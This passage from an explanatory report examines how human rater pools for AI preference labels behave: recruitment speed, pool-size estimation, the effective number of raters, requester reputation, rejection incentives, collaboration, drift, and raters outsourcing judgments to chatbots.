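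Half a second hardly matters for a preference label that takes minutes of reading, though it does matter to someone waiting for an answer from an app. The calculation of pool size also applies to preference labels if a developer sends out comparisons as a model produces them. If the developer instead posts 10,000 comparisons at once, there is a backlog from the start, and the finishing time depends mainly on the total work divided by the number of raters working.

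### Doubling up on slow tasks and replacing slow raters

A batch is finished only when its slowest task is. In the medical project, the median task took 4 minutes, but the 90th percentile was more than an hour. Raters were probably away from the screen for some of that hour, but the requester still has to wait.

Haas and colleagues tried two remedies on Mechanical Turk. The first was to duplicate slow tasks. Once every task in a batch had a rater, anyone who became free got a copy of a task that somebody else was still doing. The system kept whichever answer came first and paid the other rater for the unfinished work. With 15 raters on call to sort pictures into birds and airplanes, this made batches 2.5 to 5 times faster and cost between about the same and twice as much. Assigning many more raters than there were tasks helped little further and frustrated raters, who kept losing tasks before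 they could finish them.

The second remedy is to replace slow raters. Suppose half the raters on the market take 60 seconds per task and the other half take 180. A pool drawn at random averages 120 seconds. If the requester dismisses the slow half and recruits replacements at random, half of the replacements will also be slow, so a quarter of the pool is now slow and the average is 90 seconds. Two more rounds bring the average to 75 and then 67.5 seconds.

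In the live test, Haas and colleagues dismissed raters who took significantly longer than eight seconds to label an image of a handwritten digit. This made little difference when each task had one image, but the work went 1.3 times faster with five images per task and 1.8 times faster with ten. These longer tasks also cost 7% to 16% less in total, because the requester paid for less waiting. The pool still improved more slowly than the calculation predicts, since a rater who is quick on one task may be slow on the next. When the researchers set the limit at two or four seconds, even fast raters exceeded it, and the pool returned to the market's average speed.

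The two methods interfered with each other at first. When a second rater's answer cut a slow task short, the system had no record of how long the first rater would have taken. This made slow raters look fast, and the number dismissed per batch fell from about 30 to fewer than 5. Haas and colleagues had to estimate the missing times from how often each rater's tasks were cut short.

The complete system collected 500 labels about seven times as fast as an ordinary posting on the open market. That comparison overstates the system's advantage, because the researchers started timing when the first task went to the waiting pool and didn't count the time they had spent recruiting the pool.

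Both methods change whose judgements the developer collects. This matters little when raters identify birds or digits, which have right answers, but it matters more when they give preferences. The fastest rater in the medical project averaged 28.5 seconds a task and could do eight times as many as the median rater. If quick readers tend to prefer short answers, a system that keeps the first label will record a stronger preference for short answers, even though no rater's taste has changed. Haas and colleagues note that a requester could select raters for agreement with others instead of speed, but that would be worse for preference labels because it would remove people with minority tastes.

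### How many raters a market holds

Amazon advertised 500,000 or more raters on Mechanical Turk. This nominal pool included people who had registered and never came back. The active pool, the people who might take a task in a given period, was much smaller. Amazon did not publish its size, so outsiders had to estimate it.

Ecologists have the same difficulty with fish in a pond, and their solution is called capture-recapture. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, explain it with a small example. Someone catches five fish, tags them and puts them back. The next day's catch is four fish, one of which has a tag. If a quarter of the catch has tags, then probably a quarter of the pond does too, and the pond holds about 20 fish:

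population ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times

Rater IDs serve as the tags in a capture-recapture estimate of pool size. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports a five-cent survey posted every 15 minutes, which each rater could answer once every 30 days. The survey drew 2,812 raters in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, 593 of whom had also answered in April. The formula gives a pool of 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or about 13,400 raters.

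That estimate is too low if some raters are more likely to answer the survey than others. For example, a market of 10,000 people might contain 1,000 enthusiasts who each have a 50% chance of answering in any month, and 9,000 others who each have a 2% chance. In a typical month, 500 enthusiasts and 180 others would answer, 680 people in all. About 254 people would answer in both of two months, nearly all of them enthusiasts. The formula would then give 680 × 680 / 254, or about 1,800 people, less than a fifth of the true number.

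Difallah and colleagues corrected for this by looking at how often each rater came back over 28 months. Of the 39,461 people who answered, far more did so only once, or very many times, than would be expected if all raters were equally keen. The team fitted a curve to these counts to estimate how many raters had never answered, which brought the total to about 178,800 over the whole period. That total depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because 78% of those raters never appeared in the data. A more cautious method gave a lower bound of 97,579.

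The paper also gives a doubtful estimate that about 2,450 raters were available at any moment. It comes from multiplying the 178,800 by the average chance that a rater answered the survey in a given month. The researchers posted only about 2,880 surveys every 30 days, and raters took nearly all of them. If the researchers had posted twice as many, the same calculation would probably have produced a larger number.

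Stewart and colleagues estimated how many people a requester could reach, using 114,460 sessions from short experiments that seven psychology laboratories ran between 2012 and 2015. They used a version of the method that allows for people joining and leaving. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 raters in any three months, and all seven together could reach about 11,800. Leaving out the people who turned up most often raised the combined figure only to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues object that excluding these people does not solve the problem, because the remaining raters still differ greatly in how keen they are to take part.

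The two papers partly measure different things. A person who does one survey in two years counts toward the market's population but will rarely label anything for a particular requester. The 7,300 figure is more useful for planning a project, though it describes short surveys on a market that has since closed. A long comparison task may attract fewer people.

Both papers found high turnover. Stewart and colleagues estimate that 26% of the raters within a laboratory's reach left each quarter, so half were gone after about seven months. Difallah and colleagues estimate that half the raters in the whole market left within 404 days. At the rate Stewart and colleagues found, only 30% of the raters within reach at the start of a one-year project would remain at the end. A large pool can therefore stay the same size all year while most of its members are replaced.

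### Who gets to the task first

A task posted to a large pool may reach only part of it. Stewart and colleagues estimated that batches of up to 30 places drew from a pool of about 3,400 people, while batches of more than 200 drew from about 11,400. Higher pay did not widen the reach. The best-paid quarter of the tasks drew from 6,200 people and the worst-paid quarter from 8,400. Both results make sense if the most active raters constantly look for new tasks and take the good ones before others see them.

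Some Mechanical Turk raters used browser scripts that watched for new tasks and accepted them at once. This reduces pick-up time to almost nothing, but raters may not start every accepted task right away, so part of the wait is recorded as work time. Scripts can also let a few raters complete most or all of a small batch. If four raters use them to take 25 comparisons each, the requester quickly receives 100 labels that reflect only four people's preferences. A limit on tasks per rater prevents this within one batch, although the same four people may be the first to accept tasks in the next. Stewart and colleagues did not measure script use, and raters who searched quickly by hand could have produced the same pattern, so the size of the scripts' effect is uncertain.

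A batch that fills within an hour also draws on a narrower pool, because only people awake at that time can rate it. In the survey by Difallah and colleagues, Americans made up about 45% of the raters at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight. If a developer posts one batch of comparisons in the morning and another at night, the preferences may differ because the raters come from a different mix of countries.

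Jain and colleagues found that pick-up times were longer in batches with many items, because the same raters had to finish the early items before starting the later ones. Raters in these batches also worked faster and disagreed less. The median rate of disagreement between two raters was 8.6% in batches of at least 56 items and 16.9% in smaller ones. The researchers suggest that raters improve with repetition or that big batches attract more serious people. For tasks that asked for a rating, which are the closest to preference labels, batch size made no significant difference to agreement.

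### The effective number of raters

The number of people who took part in a project says little about how many people's judgements shaped the result. Suppose 100 raters label a dataset, but 20 of them do 90% of the work. This is about as uneven as the picture tasks that Hata and colleagues studied. The effective number of raters allows for such imbalance:

effective number = 1 / Σ s_i²

Here s_i is rater i's share of the labels. If each of the 100 raters supplied 1% of the labels, the effective number would be 100. In the uneven case, each of the 20 busy raters supplies 4.5% and each of the other 80 supplies 0.125%. The squared shares add up to 0.0406, so the effective number is 1/0.0406, or about 25. The 80 occasional raters add about as much as five more busy raters would.

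The simple two-catch estimate from capture-recapture equals the effective number of raters if each rater's share of the labels is proportional to their chance of turning up. In the example of 10,000 people with 1,000 enthusiasts, the estimate of 1,800 is too low as a head count but correct as a measure of how many people the labels represent.

To see how this affects reliability, suppose a developer wants to know how often raters prefer the longer of two answers. Each rater has a personal rate, perhaps 45% for one and 60% for another. The pooled result is an average of these rates, weighted by label shares, plus some chance variation in the individual choices. If raters are independent of each other and their shares are unrelated to their tastes, its variance is:

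variance of the pooled rate = σ_b² / effective number of raters + σ_w² / number of labels

The first term comes from differences between raters, whose personal rates have a standard deviation of σ_b. The second comes from variation within each rater's choices, with variance σ_w². For illustration, take σ_b = 0.10, which puts about two thirds of raters within ten points of the average, and σ_w² = 0.25, the most a two-way choice allows. With 10,000 labels spread equally over 20 raters, the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is:

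√(0.01/20 + 0.25/10,000) ≈ 0.023

With 500 raters, the standard error is 0.007. If the longer answer wins 52% of the comparisons, that result is about three standard errors from an even split, which is strong evidence of a preference. With 20 raters, the same 52% is less than one standard error away and could easily be due to which raters happened to sign up.

Collecting more labels from the same raters barely reduces the standard error. If the 20 raters supplied 100,000 labels instead of 10,000, it would fall only from 0.0229 to 0.0224. The uneven pool of 100 raters does little better, with a standard error of 0.021, but 100 raters with equal shares would lower it to 0.011. Treating the 10,000 labels as independent, without accounting for raters, would give 0.005 for each of these pools.

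A large pool averages out personal taste but not a bias that everyone shares. If all the raters see the longer answer first, or all live in one country, a pool of 500 will give a very precise but biased estimate.

### Several raters on one pair

A requester who also wants a reliable answer for each pair needs to ask several people about it. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) studied 250,000 answers from 3,000 raters on Microsoft's in-house platform, covering 2,700 questions with at least 50 answers each. The researchers measured how easy a question was by the gap between the shares of the two most popular answers, and found that the gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range.

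No fixed number of raters suits every question, because the gap in support between answers varies. If 90% of people would choose answer A, a majority vote of three raters picks A 97% of the time. If 55% would, three raters pick A only 57% of the time, and even 101 raters do so only about 84% of the time. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend a stopping rule, under which more raters are added until one answer is clearly ahead. They also found that good and poor raters did about equally well on easy questions and differed mainly on hard ones. Their rule weights raters almost equally at first and gives more weight to those with good records as a question turns out to be harder.

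This approach assumes that every rater is most likely to choose the same answer, which is reasonable for deciding whether a web page is spam. Where a 55–45 split reflects settled differences of taste, more raters would measure the split more accurately but would not make either answer correct. Giving extra weight to raters with good records would then only favour those who usually side with the majority. Repeated labelling also reduces the number of pairs covered, since 10,000 labels at three per pair cover only 3,333 pairs.

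### What a larger pool costs

A large pool finishes sooner and averages out more personal taste, but each rater gets less practice and the requester has more people to train. We can calculate the size of this trade-off for 10,000 comparisons using the earlier illustration, in which a rater takes 120 seconds for the first comparison and 13% less time with each doubling of experience. We also assume that every rater needs an hour of training, that all raters start together, and that tastes vary as much as they did above.

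| | 20 raters | 100 raters | 500 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per rater | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Labelling time for each rater | 6 hours | 1.6 hours | 27 minutes |
| Labelling time for the whole pool | 120 hours | 164 hours | 221 hours |
| Training time for the whole pool | 20 hours | 100 hours | 500 hours |
| Standard error | 2.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

Increasing the pool from 20 raters to 100 adds 124 hours of paid time and halves the standard error. A further increase to 500 adds another 457 hours but lowers the standard error by less than half a point. When answers are long, practice saves less time than these figures imply, because it shortens reading time only a little. The figures also exclude the time needed to recruit 500 people.

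Training can make a small pool nearly as reliable as a large untrained one, but only if the requester wants raters to apply a set standard. If an hour of instruction reduced the spread between raters from 10 points to 3, 20 trained raters would have a standard error of 0.8 points, close to that of 500 untrained raters.

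## How the relationship with the requester affects speed and quality

On an open market, raters choose whom to work for. A Mechanical Turk requester could reject a rater's work and keep it without paying, so raters had good reason to find out how a requester treated raters before accepting a task. A requester's reputation therefore affects who takes the task and how soon. The risk of rejection keeps some raters away and may make others cautious. Those who stay learn the requester's rules, and some can ask about anything the rules leave unclear.

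### How Turkopticon rated requesters

Amazon gave requesters an approval rate for every rater but gave raters no comparable record of requesters. In *Turkopticon*, Irani and Silberman (2013) asked Mechanical Turk raters what a workers' bill of rights should contain. Of the 67 who replied, 35 felt requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment.

The two researchers used the replies to design Turkopticon, a website and browser extension. Raters scored each requester from 1 to 5 on communication, generosity, fairness and promptness. The extension showed these scores in the list of tasks, with a link to written reviews. By January 2016, raters had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters (Silberman and Irani, 2016, *Operating an employer reputation system*).

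Anyone could post a review of a requester and nobody verified it, so the ratings might have been unreliable. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) tested them with an audit. One research assistant picked tasks from requesters with good, bad or no ratings, and another did the tasks without knowing the requesters' ratings. Well-rated requesters rejected about 1% of the work, unrated ones 4% and badly rated ones 7%. Well-rated requesters took an average of 1.7 days to reach a decision, and badly rated ones took 3.7.

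### What a good reputation is worth

To measure the effect of ratings on recruitment, Benson and colleagues opened 36 requester accounts. They gave 12 accounts 8 to 12 good reviews each, gave another 12 a similar number of bad reviews, and left the rest unrated. They rotated the accounts over three days, posting the same task for an hour at a time. For 20 cents, raters looked at a picture of a grocery receipt and typed in the name, quantity and price of each alcoholic item.

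Compared with badly rated accounts, well-rated accounts received finished work 84% faster and unrated accounts 36% faster. At those rates, a batch that took a well-rated requester 10 hours would take an unrated one about 13.5 hours and a badly rated one more than 18. The researchers describe well-rated accounts as about 50% faster than unrated ones, but their estimates imply about 35%.

The figures leave out the last 12 hours, during which a rater noticed how similar the accounts were and posted a list of them on Reddit. With those hours included, the lead over badly rated accounts rises to about 105%, but the lead over unrated accounts is not statistically significant.

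Only some raters saw the ratings. When the researchers asked 100 raters how they decided whether to work for an unfamiliar requester, 55 mentioned Turkopticon. If all 55 avoided badly rated accounts and the rest ignored the ratings, a badly rated account would keep 45% of its raters, so a well-rated account would fill its tasks 2.2 times as fast as a badly rated one. The measured ratio was slightly lower, at 1.8 to 2.1, so most raters who saw a bad rating probably stayed away.

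A requester's bad reputation therefore changes who does the work as well as how quickly it gets done. Silberman and Irani believe that most professional raters on Mechanical Turk used Turkopticon, which would leave badly rated requesters with a larger share of casual raters. This made no visible difference to quality in the receipt task, where between 61% and 63% of submissions in each of the three groups were free of errors. Casual and professional raters might still have different preferences.

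Requesters with a bad reputation can recruit as fast as those with a good one, but only by paying much more. Benson and colleagues estimate that a badly rated requester would have had to pay 59 cents to recruit as fast as a well-rated one paying 20 cents. This figure is rough because it relies on an earlier estimate that a 10% rise in pay brings in about 4% more raters.

A requester's Turkopticon rating matters less when raters already know the requester. Turkopticon's servers failed seven times during the study period, each lasting about ten and a half hours on average. During these failures, raters did less work for little-known requesters with good ratings and more for well-known ones. Badly rated requesters saw little change, presumably because raters who used Turkopticon already avoided them.

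The experiment covers only recruitment. The researchers answered no messages and paid nobody until it was over, so raters learned almost nothing about the accounts from working for them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether good treatment keeps raters longer or makes them more careful. Benson and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that a requester known for approving everything will attract people who make little effort, but they found no sign of this in the receipts.

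### How raters respond to the risk of rejection

A rejection cost a Mechanical Turk rater the payment and also lowered their approval rate. For example, a rater with 4 rejections in 200 tasks has an approval rate of 98%. One more rejection lowers it to 97.5%, and the rater then needs 49 approvals in a row to get back to 98%. Until then, they can't take any task that requires a 98% approval rate.

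Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed raters in the United States about this risk. They kept about 150 of the 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. About 36% of raters said a requester's approval rate influenced whether they started a task, and 40% said it influenced how much effort they made. The second figure is ambiguous, because a rater might take extra care for a strict requester or make less effort for one who may refuse to pay anyway.

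Some precautions do nothing for quality. For example, 41.5% of raters said that when a requester set a minimum time, they did other things until it had passed. About 22% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast, so raters had some reason to fear seeming too quick.

Pay affects who accepts the work. The median rater in the survey wanted at least $12 an hour, but Huang and colleagues warn that very high pay attracts spammers. One rater explained that such pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. The researchers recommend paying around $15 an hour and spending any extra money on bonuses, which 73% of raters said would increase their effort. Several added that a bonus works only if they trust the requester to pay it.

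All of this evidence is self-reported by raters. The pass-mark experiment by Hata and colleagues recorded what raters did, and there a stricter standard drove people away but did not significantly change their accuracy.

When a task has no right answer, caution can mean conformity. Silberman and Irani describe software that gives a task to two raters and pays both if they agree. If they disagree, the software asks a third rater and refuses to pay whichever of the first two is outvoted. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, and a rater who prefers B guesses as much. The rater's chances of payment are:

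choosing A: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%

choosing B: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%

Raters who prefer B nearly halve their chance of payment by answering honestly. If half of them choose A to be safe, A's share of the labels rises from 70% to 85%. Agreement between raters also rises, which the requester could easily mistake for better work.

### Screening by past approvals

Requesters can avoid rejecting much work by admitting only raters with a long record of approvals. This shifts the burden to newcomers, who have to build up that record on whatever tasks are open to them. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that requesters commonly asked for 5,000 approved tasks. In Reddit posts, raters reported taking from a month to a year to reach that number, with a median of 2.25 months.

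The paper's abstract describes this as full-time effort, but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in total. Workers would earn about $500 for those hours at the median Mechanical Turk wage of $2.54 an hour, which Kummerfeld takes from an earlier study, and about $1,400 at the US federal minimum wage. Both the hours and the lost earnings are rough estimates because they depend on a handful of people who chose to post about their progress.

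Kummerfeld also tested whether the records predict good work. Raters in 15 groups, defined by approval rate and number of approved tasks, did one of two tasks. The harder task was to mark every mention of two people or things in a short document, and the easier one was to score how positive or negative ten pieces of text were. Groups with approval rates below 99% did poorly on both. Among raters at 99% or above, those with more approved tasks did better on the harder task, but the middle groups did worst on the easier one. Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the requirement to 2,500 tasks without losing much quality.

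Each group had at most 15 raters per task, so chance alone could easily shift a group's success rate by 13 points or more. Selection also affected the results. The harder task was completed by 216 raters, but another 657 opened it and returned it, and returns were more common in the groups that performed best. Experienced raters may have scored well partly because those who expected to do badly withdrew before a requester could reject their work.

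Filtering raters by approval rate has a further drawback for preference labels. Raters with high approval rates have given many requesters what they wanted. That is useful when raters have to apply rules, but a pool of such people may be unusually good at guessing the expected answer and unusually inclined to give it.

### Three kinds of experience

Raters may do better for a requester they have worked for before, but not necessarily because they know that requester. General experience teaches them how the market works, which tasks to avoid and how to read instructions. Experience with the task type teaches them how to compare two long answers, whoever the requester is. Experience with one requester teaches them that requester's rules, including how to handle cases the instructions do not cover.

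Studies of long-serving raters often mix practice at a task with familiarity with the requester. The people who described pictures for Hata and colleagues were practicing the task and getting used to one research team's rules at the same time, as were the raters who returned to the COVID-19 task run by Roitero and colleagues. Kummerfeld comes closer to isolating general experience, because each rater did a task only once. But you can't tell from a count of approved tasks whether a rater had done similar work before.

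Moving raters between requesters would help separate the effect of experience with the task type from the effect of familiarity with the requester. Suppose requesters A and B both want comparisons of medical answers, but A's rules favour completeness and B's favour brevity. Suppose also that raters new to comparisons agree with B's staff on 70% of pairs, raters who have done 500 comparisons for A agree on 76% when they first switch to B, and raters who have done 500 for B agree on 84%. The 6-point gain from working for A carries over to B, so it comes from experience with the task type. The remaining 8 points come from knowing B's rules and having no habits from A to unlearn.

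The researcher would have to assign raters to A and B at random. If raters chose for themselves, those who already liked brief answers would have fewer disputes with B and be more likely to stay. Their higher agreement would be a selection effect.

The split between general skill and knowledge of a requester's rules matters when the requester decides whether to keep its raters or hire new ones. It can recruit people who already know how to compare medical answers, but they still have to learn its rules. If most of the benefit comes from knowing those rules, the requester loses more each time a rater leaves, and that knowledge is hard to build up in a market where a quarter of the reachable raters leave every three months.

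### Learning the requester's taste

Raters learn what a requester likes from the examples in the instructions, from rejections and bonuses, and from who gets invited back. As they learn, they agree with the requester more often. Whether this improves the labels depends on what the requester wants to find out.

Suppose a requester likes short answers and a rater likes detailed ones. At first the rater follows their own taste, and their choices match the requester's on 70% of pairs. After a few rejections, the rater picks the answer the requester would prefer on half of the pairs where they disagree, and the match rises to 85%.

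If the instructions call for short answers, the share of wrong labels has halved, from 30% to 15%. If the requester wanted to know what the rater prefers, every label was right at the start, and 15% are now wrong because they repeat the requester's opinion instead of giving the rater's. The labels are the same in both cases, so every measure of agreement calculated from them is also the same.

A rater who has read a hundred explanations of why the shorter answer is better may come to prefer shorter answers. Their labels would still be honest, but would no longer reflect the preferences of the people the rater was supposed to represent.

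Requesters often want some of each. They may have fixed rules about dangerous advice but no view on which joke is funnier. It would then make sense to reject work for breaking the safety rules, but not for an unusual taste in jokes. Raters can't be expected to make this distinction unless the requester tells them in the instructions which choices will be graded and which are up to them.

### Asking the requester

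A rater who doesn't understand the rules can ask the requester, but many requesters on Mechanical Turk didn't reply. One large requester told Irani and Silberman that looking at an email cost more than the rater had earned from the task. If many raters disputed their results, the head of one crowdsourcing company would have his team look into revising its system for marking answers, but the team rarely reversed the original decisions.

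A requester can reasonably ignore messages from a rater who does one 20-cent task and leaves, but has less reason to ignore a rater who will do 500 comparisons. If that rater misreads a rule that affects 20% of pairs, the requester will receive 100 wrong labels, which cost $50 at 50 cents each. A five-minute reply from an employee who earns $60 an hour costs $5.

There is some evidence that contact improves raters' work. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of the Turkomatic system, in which results improved when requesters could step in and talk to raters during a project. It also describes LeadGenius, a company whose raters could chat with each other and ask a junior manager questions throughout their shifts. These examples involve more complicated work than choosing between two answers, so the benefit for preference labels may be smaller.

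Raters told Huang and colleagues that tasks asking for subjective ratings often confused them, and 69% wanted the requester to explain the purpose of the question. When raters compare two medical answers, for example, it helps to know whether the reader will be a doctor or a worried parent. But a requester who says the aim is to make the model less wordy is in effect telling raters to pick the shorter answer.

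Answering a rater's question privately can also lead raters to apply different standards. If one rater asks whether a polite refusal counts as helpful and is told that it does, the others will keep using their own interpretations. Sending the answer to everyone solves this if the requester wants a single standard, but it shifts the whole pool's judgments in one direction, which is a problem if the requester wants independent opinions.

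### When raters ask each other

Raters who can't get an answer from the requester often turn to other raters. Gray and colleagues interviewed 118 raters in India and surveyed raters on four platforms. One interviewee said requesters were slow to reply and it was easier to ask friends. Raters told each other which requesters approved work and phoned each other when a good task appeared.

To see how common this was, the researchers posted a 25-cent Mechanical Turk task that asked raters to mark their location on a map. Of 4,856 responses, 41% came from people who had heard about the task on an online forum and 36% from people who had found it by searching the site. On days when more than 100 people did the task, 55% of them came from forums, compared with 22% on quieter days. Raters had good reason to recommend such a short, well-paid task, so a long comparison task might spread less widely.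 Still, a single forum post can fill a batch with people who read the same advice.

Some raters also share the work. About 10% of those surveyed said that when they didn't understand a task's instructions, they usually asked a forum, a friend or a relative. One married couple passed tasks to each other, with the wife taking language tasks and the husband visual ones. A requester who saw their two accounts would not have known which of them had chosen each label.

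Majority votes and standard errors usually rely on raters judging independently. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time. If they work separately, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If two of them always discuss the question and give the same answer, those two decide every vote, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Gray and colleagues warn that correlated answers can skew a majority vote, but they did not measure how correlated raters' answers were.

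Even a weak correlation can cancel the benefit of a large pool. If the correlation between any two raters' personal rates is ρ and n raters supply equal shares, the first term in the variance of the pooled rate becomes:

σ_b² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With σ_b = 0.10 and 10,000 labels, as before, 500 independent raters give a standard error of 0.7 points. A correlation of 0.05 between raters raises it to 2.3 points, the same as for 20 independent raters. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but it shows why a requester should not treat 500 members of one forum as 500 separate opinions.

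Discussion can still be useful when raters have to apply set rules. Raters who learn the rules from a forum will make fewer mistakes if the explanation there is correct, but will all make the same mistake if it is wrong. Vendors may reduce this kind of contact. Gray and colleagues found relatively little collaboration on Microsoft's in-house platform, where vendors managed the raters, and suggest that this arrangement may be one reason. But raters who never speak to each other can still share a manager, and a manager who misreads the rules can pass the mistake on to all of them.

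## How a rater's standards move over time

Drift is a change over time in how the same rater would judge the same item. A rater can change some labels without a change in standards. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers in January, picks the longer answer in 50 of them, and judges the same pairs again in June. Twenty choices change. If ten switch to the longer answer and ten to the shorter, the rater still picks the longer answer 50 times. If 18 switch to the longer answer and two to the shorter, the count rises to 66. The June labels match the January labels on 80% of the pairs in both cases, but only the second case suggests drift.

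Raters can be randomly inconsistent even if their standards don't change. A rater might have a 70% chance of picking A over B each time they see the pair, because the answers are close or because they sometimes misread one. If shown the pair twice, this rater would give different answers 42% of the time, and that rate would stay the same from month to month. Drift would change the 70% chance, perhaps to 85% or 50%.

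The stable accuracy that Hata and colleagues found doesn't rule out drift, because their majority-vote reference would have moved with the raters.

### Fatigue and the order of items

Fatigue can change a rater's choices within an hour. A tired rater may simply guess more often. If a rater normally picks the more accurate answer in 80% of pairs but guesses on 30% of them late in a session, the late rate is:

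0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

Guessing pulls any uneven split in a rater's choices towards 50/50. A tired rater may instead fall back on a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, which biases the labels in one direction. A rater who normally favours neither length but uses this shortcut on 30% of late pairs will pick the longer answer in 65% of all late pairs.

Either way, the effect should grow during a session and fade after a rest. A requester could see it by plotting labels against the time since each rater started work, but weekly averages would hide it.

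Two public datasets show how researchers try to limit the effects of rater fatigue. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and score the answers. They told the models to keep each answer to 50 words or fewer, partly to spare the raters. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests. The raters first filled in 60 questionnaire items and took a two-minute break. The whole task took a median of 65 minutes. Each rater saw the requests in a different random order, which spreads the effects of fatigue evenly across the requests but does not prevent them.

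A rater's score can also depend on the item they have just seen. A mediocre answer may look good after five terrible ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The effect should last for only a few items and make each score correlate with the quality of the item before it. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether preference labels record real preferences, cites 1992 research in which presentation order influenced people's choices. If every rater works through the same batch in the same order, each item always follows the same one, so the contrast effects do not cancel out.

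Pairwise comparison gives some protection against shifting standards, because a run of terrible answers makes both answers in the next pair look better. It doesn't prevent order effects within a pair, where a rater may read the first answer closely and skim the second.

### Strictness and changed readings of the rules

Over weeks or months, raters may become stricter or more lenient. Researchers in educational testing, among them Carol Myford and Edward Wolfe, study this problem in people who mark essays and call it rater severity drift. In a simple version of the models they use, each rater has a severity, and the chance that a rater passes a piece of work depends on how far its quality exceeds that severity:

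P(pass) = σ(quality − severity)

An essay of quality 2 has a 73% chance of passing with a marker whose severity is 1. If the marker's severity rises to 1.5, the chance falls to 62%, so a candidate's result depends partly on when the marker reads their essay.

Severity drift is less of a threat to preference labels. If a rater of severity s compares answers A and B, the severity drops out of the difference:

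(q_A − s) − (q_B − s) = q_A − q_B

When raters must choose one of two answers, a rater who has become harsher about everything still picks the same one. This harshness affects the data only when raters score answers one at a time, as in PRISM and PluriHarms, or can reject both answers in a pair.

A rater who becomes stricter about one quality in particular will change their choices. Suppose answer A is two points more accurate than B, while B is three points better written. If the rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, A leads by 0.5 points and wins 62% of the time. If the weights shift to 0.5 each, B leads by 0.5 points and A wins only 38% of the time. The rater's choices would change in pairs where accuracy and style conflict, but hardly at all in pairs where the more accurate answer is also better written.

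The weight a rater gives each criterion can shift slowly as the rater gets used to the work, or suddenly when the rater reinterprets the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A single rater can also switch between these meanings after a message from the requester, a new example in the guidelines or a conversation with a colleague.

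A sudden change in how a rater interprets the task lowers agreement between labels given before and after it, but not within either period. Suppose the change comes at the end of the first month, the old and new interpretations disagree on 25% of pairs, and the rater applies each one perfectly. Repeated pairs would match 100% of the time within either month, but only 75% of the time across the two. Consistency checks within a single month would therefore miss the change.

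Some changes of this kind are improvements. If the rater misunderstood the guidelines at first and understands them now, the early labels are the ones to discard.

### Raters who pass the work to a language model

A rater's labels can also change because another person or a program has started producing them. The 46% that TechRadar reported for Mechanical Turk is the upper end of an estimate by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid 44 raters a dollar per summary to condense medical journal abstracts to about 100 words, and had 46 summaries after removing duplicates.

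To estimate how many of the 46 summaries came from a language model, the researchers trained a classifier on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT. It was right on 99% of test summaries. It scored 21 of the 46 (46%) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33%) as almost certainly synthetic. With so few summaries, the margins are wide, from 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20% to 45% for the lower one.

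The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that raters had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, though some had only copied phrases from the original abstract. The classifier marked all five summaries without pasting as human, which suggests that it rarely misclassified human-written summaries.

The study is more than three years old and covers a writing task that a chatbot does easily, so it cannot show how many preference raters use language models now. Raters can also easily hand over a choice between two answers by pasting both into a chatbot and asking which is better. The requester then receives only a click, with no text for a classifier to examine.

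Labels that raters get from a chatbot might look excellent, because a chatbot doesn't get tired and raters who consult the same one will tend to agree. Suppose 40% of the labels come from a chatbot that picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, while the remaining raters pick it in 50%. The pool's rate is then 58%. If raters took up the chatbot gradually, the rate would have risen slowly from 50%. If an update later makes the chatbot pick the longer answer only 60% of the time, the pool's rate drops to 54% almost immediately, although no rater's taste has changed.

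### How often raters contradict themselves

To measure rater consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. The cutoff was 0.90 in PRISM, but they lowered it to 0.70 in PluriHarms because nobody there rated the same prompt twice. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

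By this test, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

In PRISM, the result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers counted. In an appendix, they applied the same 0.90 cutoff to 43,933 pairs and found 54.9% inconsistent. Many of the 136 inconsistent pairs were also not repeats, because almost all had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In most of the other 71, a rater had given different scores to different answers, as raters should.

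The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness, because two similar prompts in that dataset may differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same request into the final set. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm.

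They judged the other three pairs equivalent apart from the wording. Raters' scores for these differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

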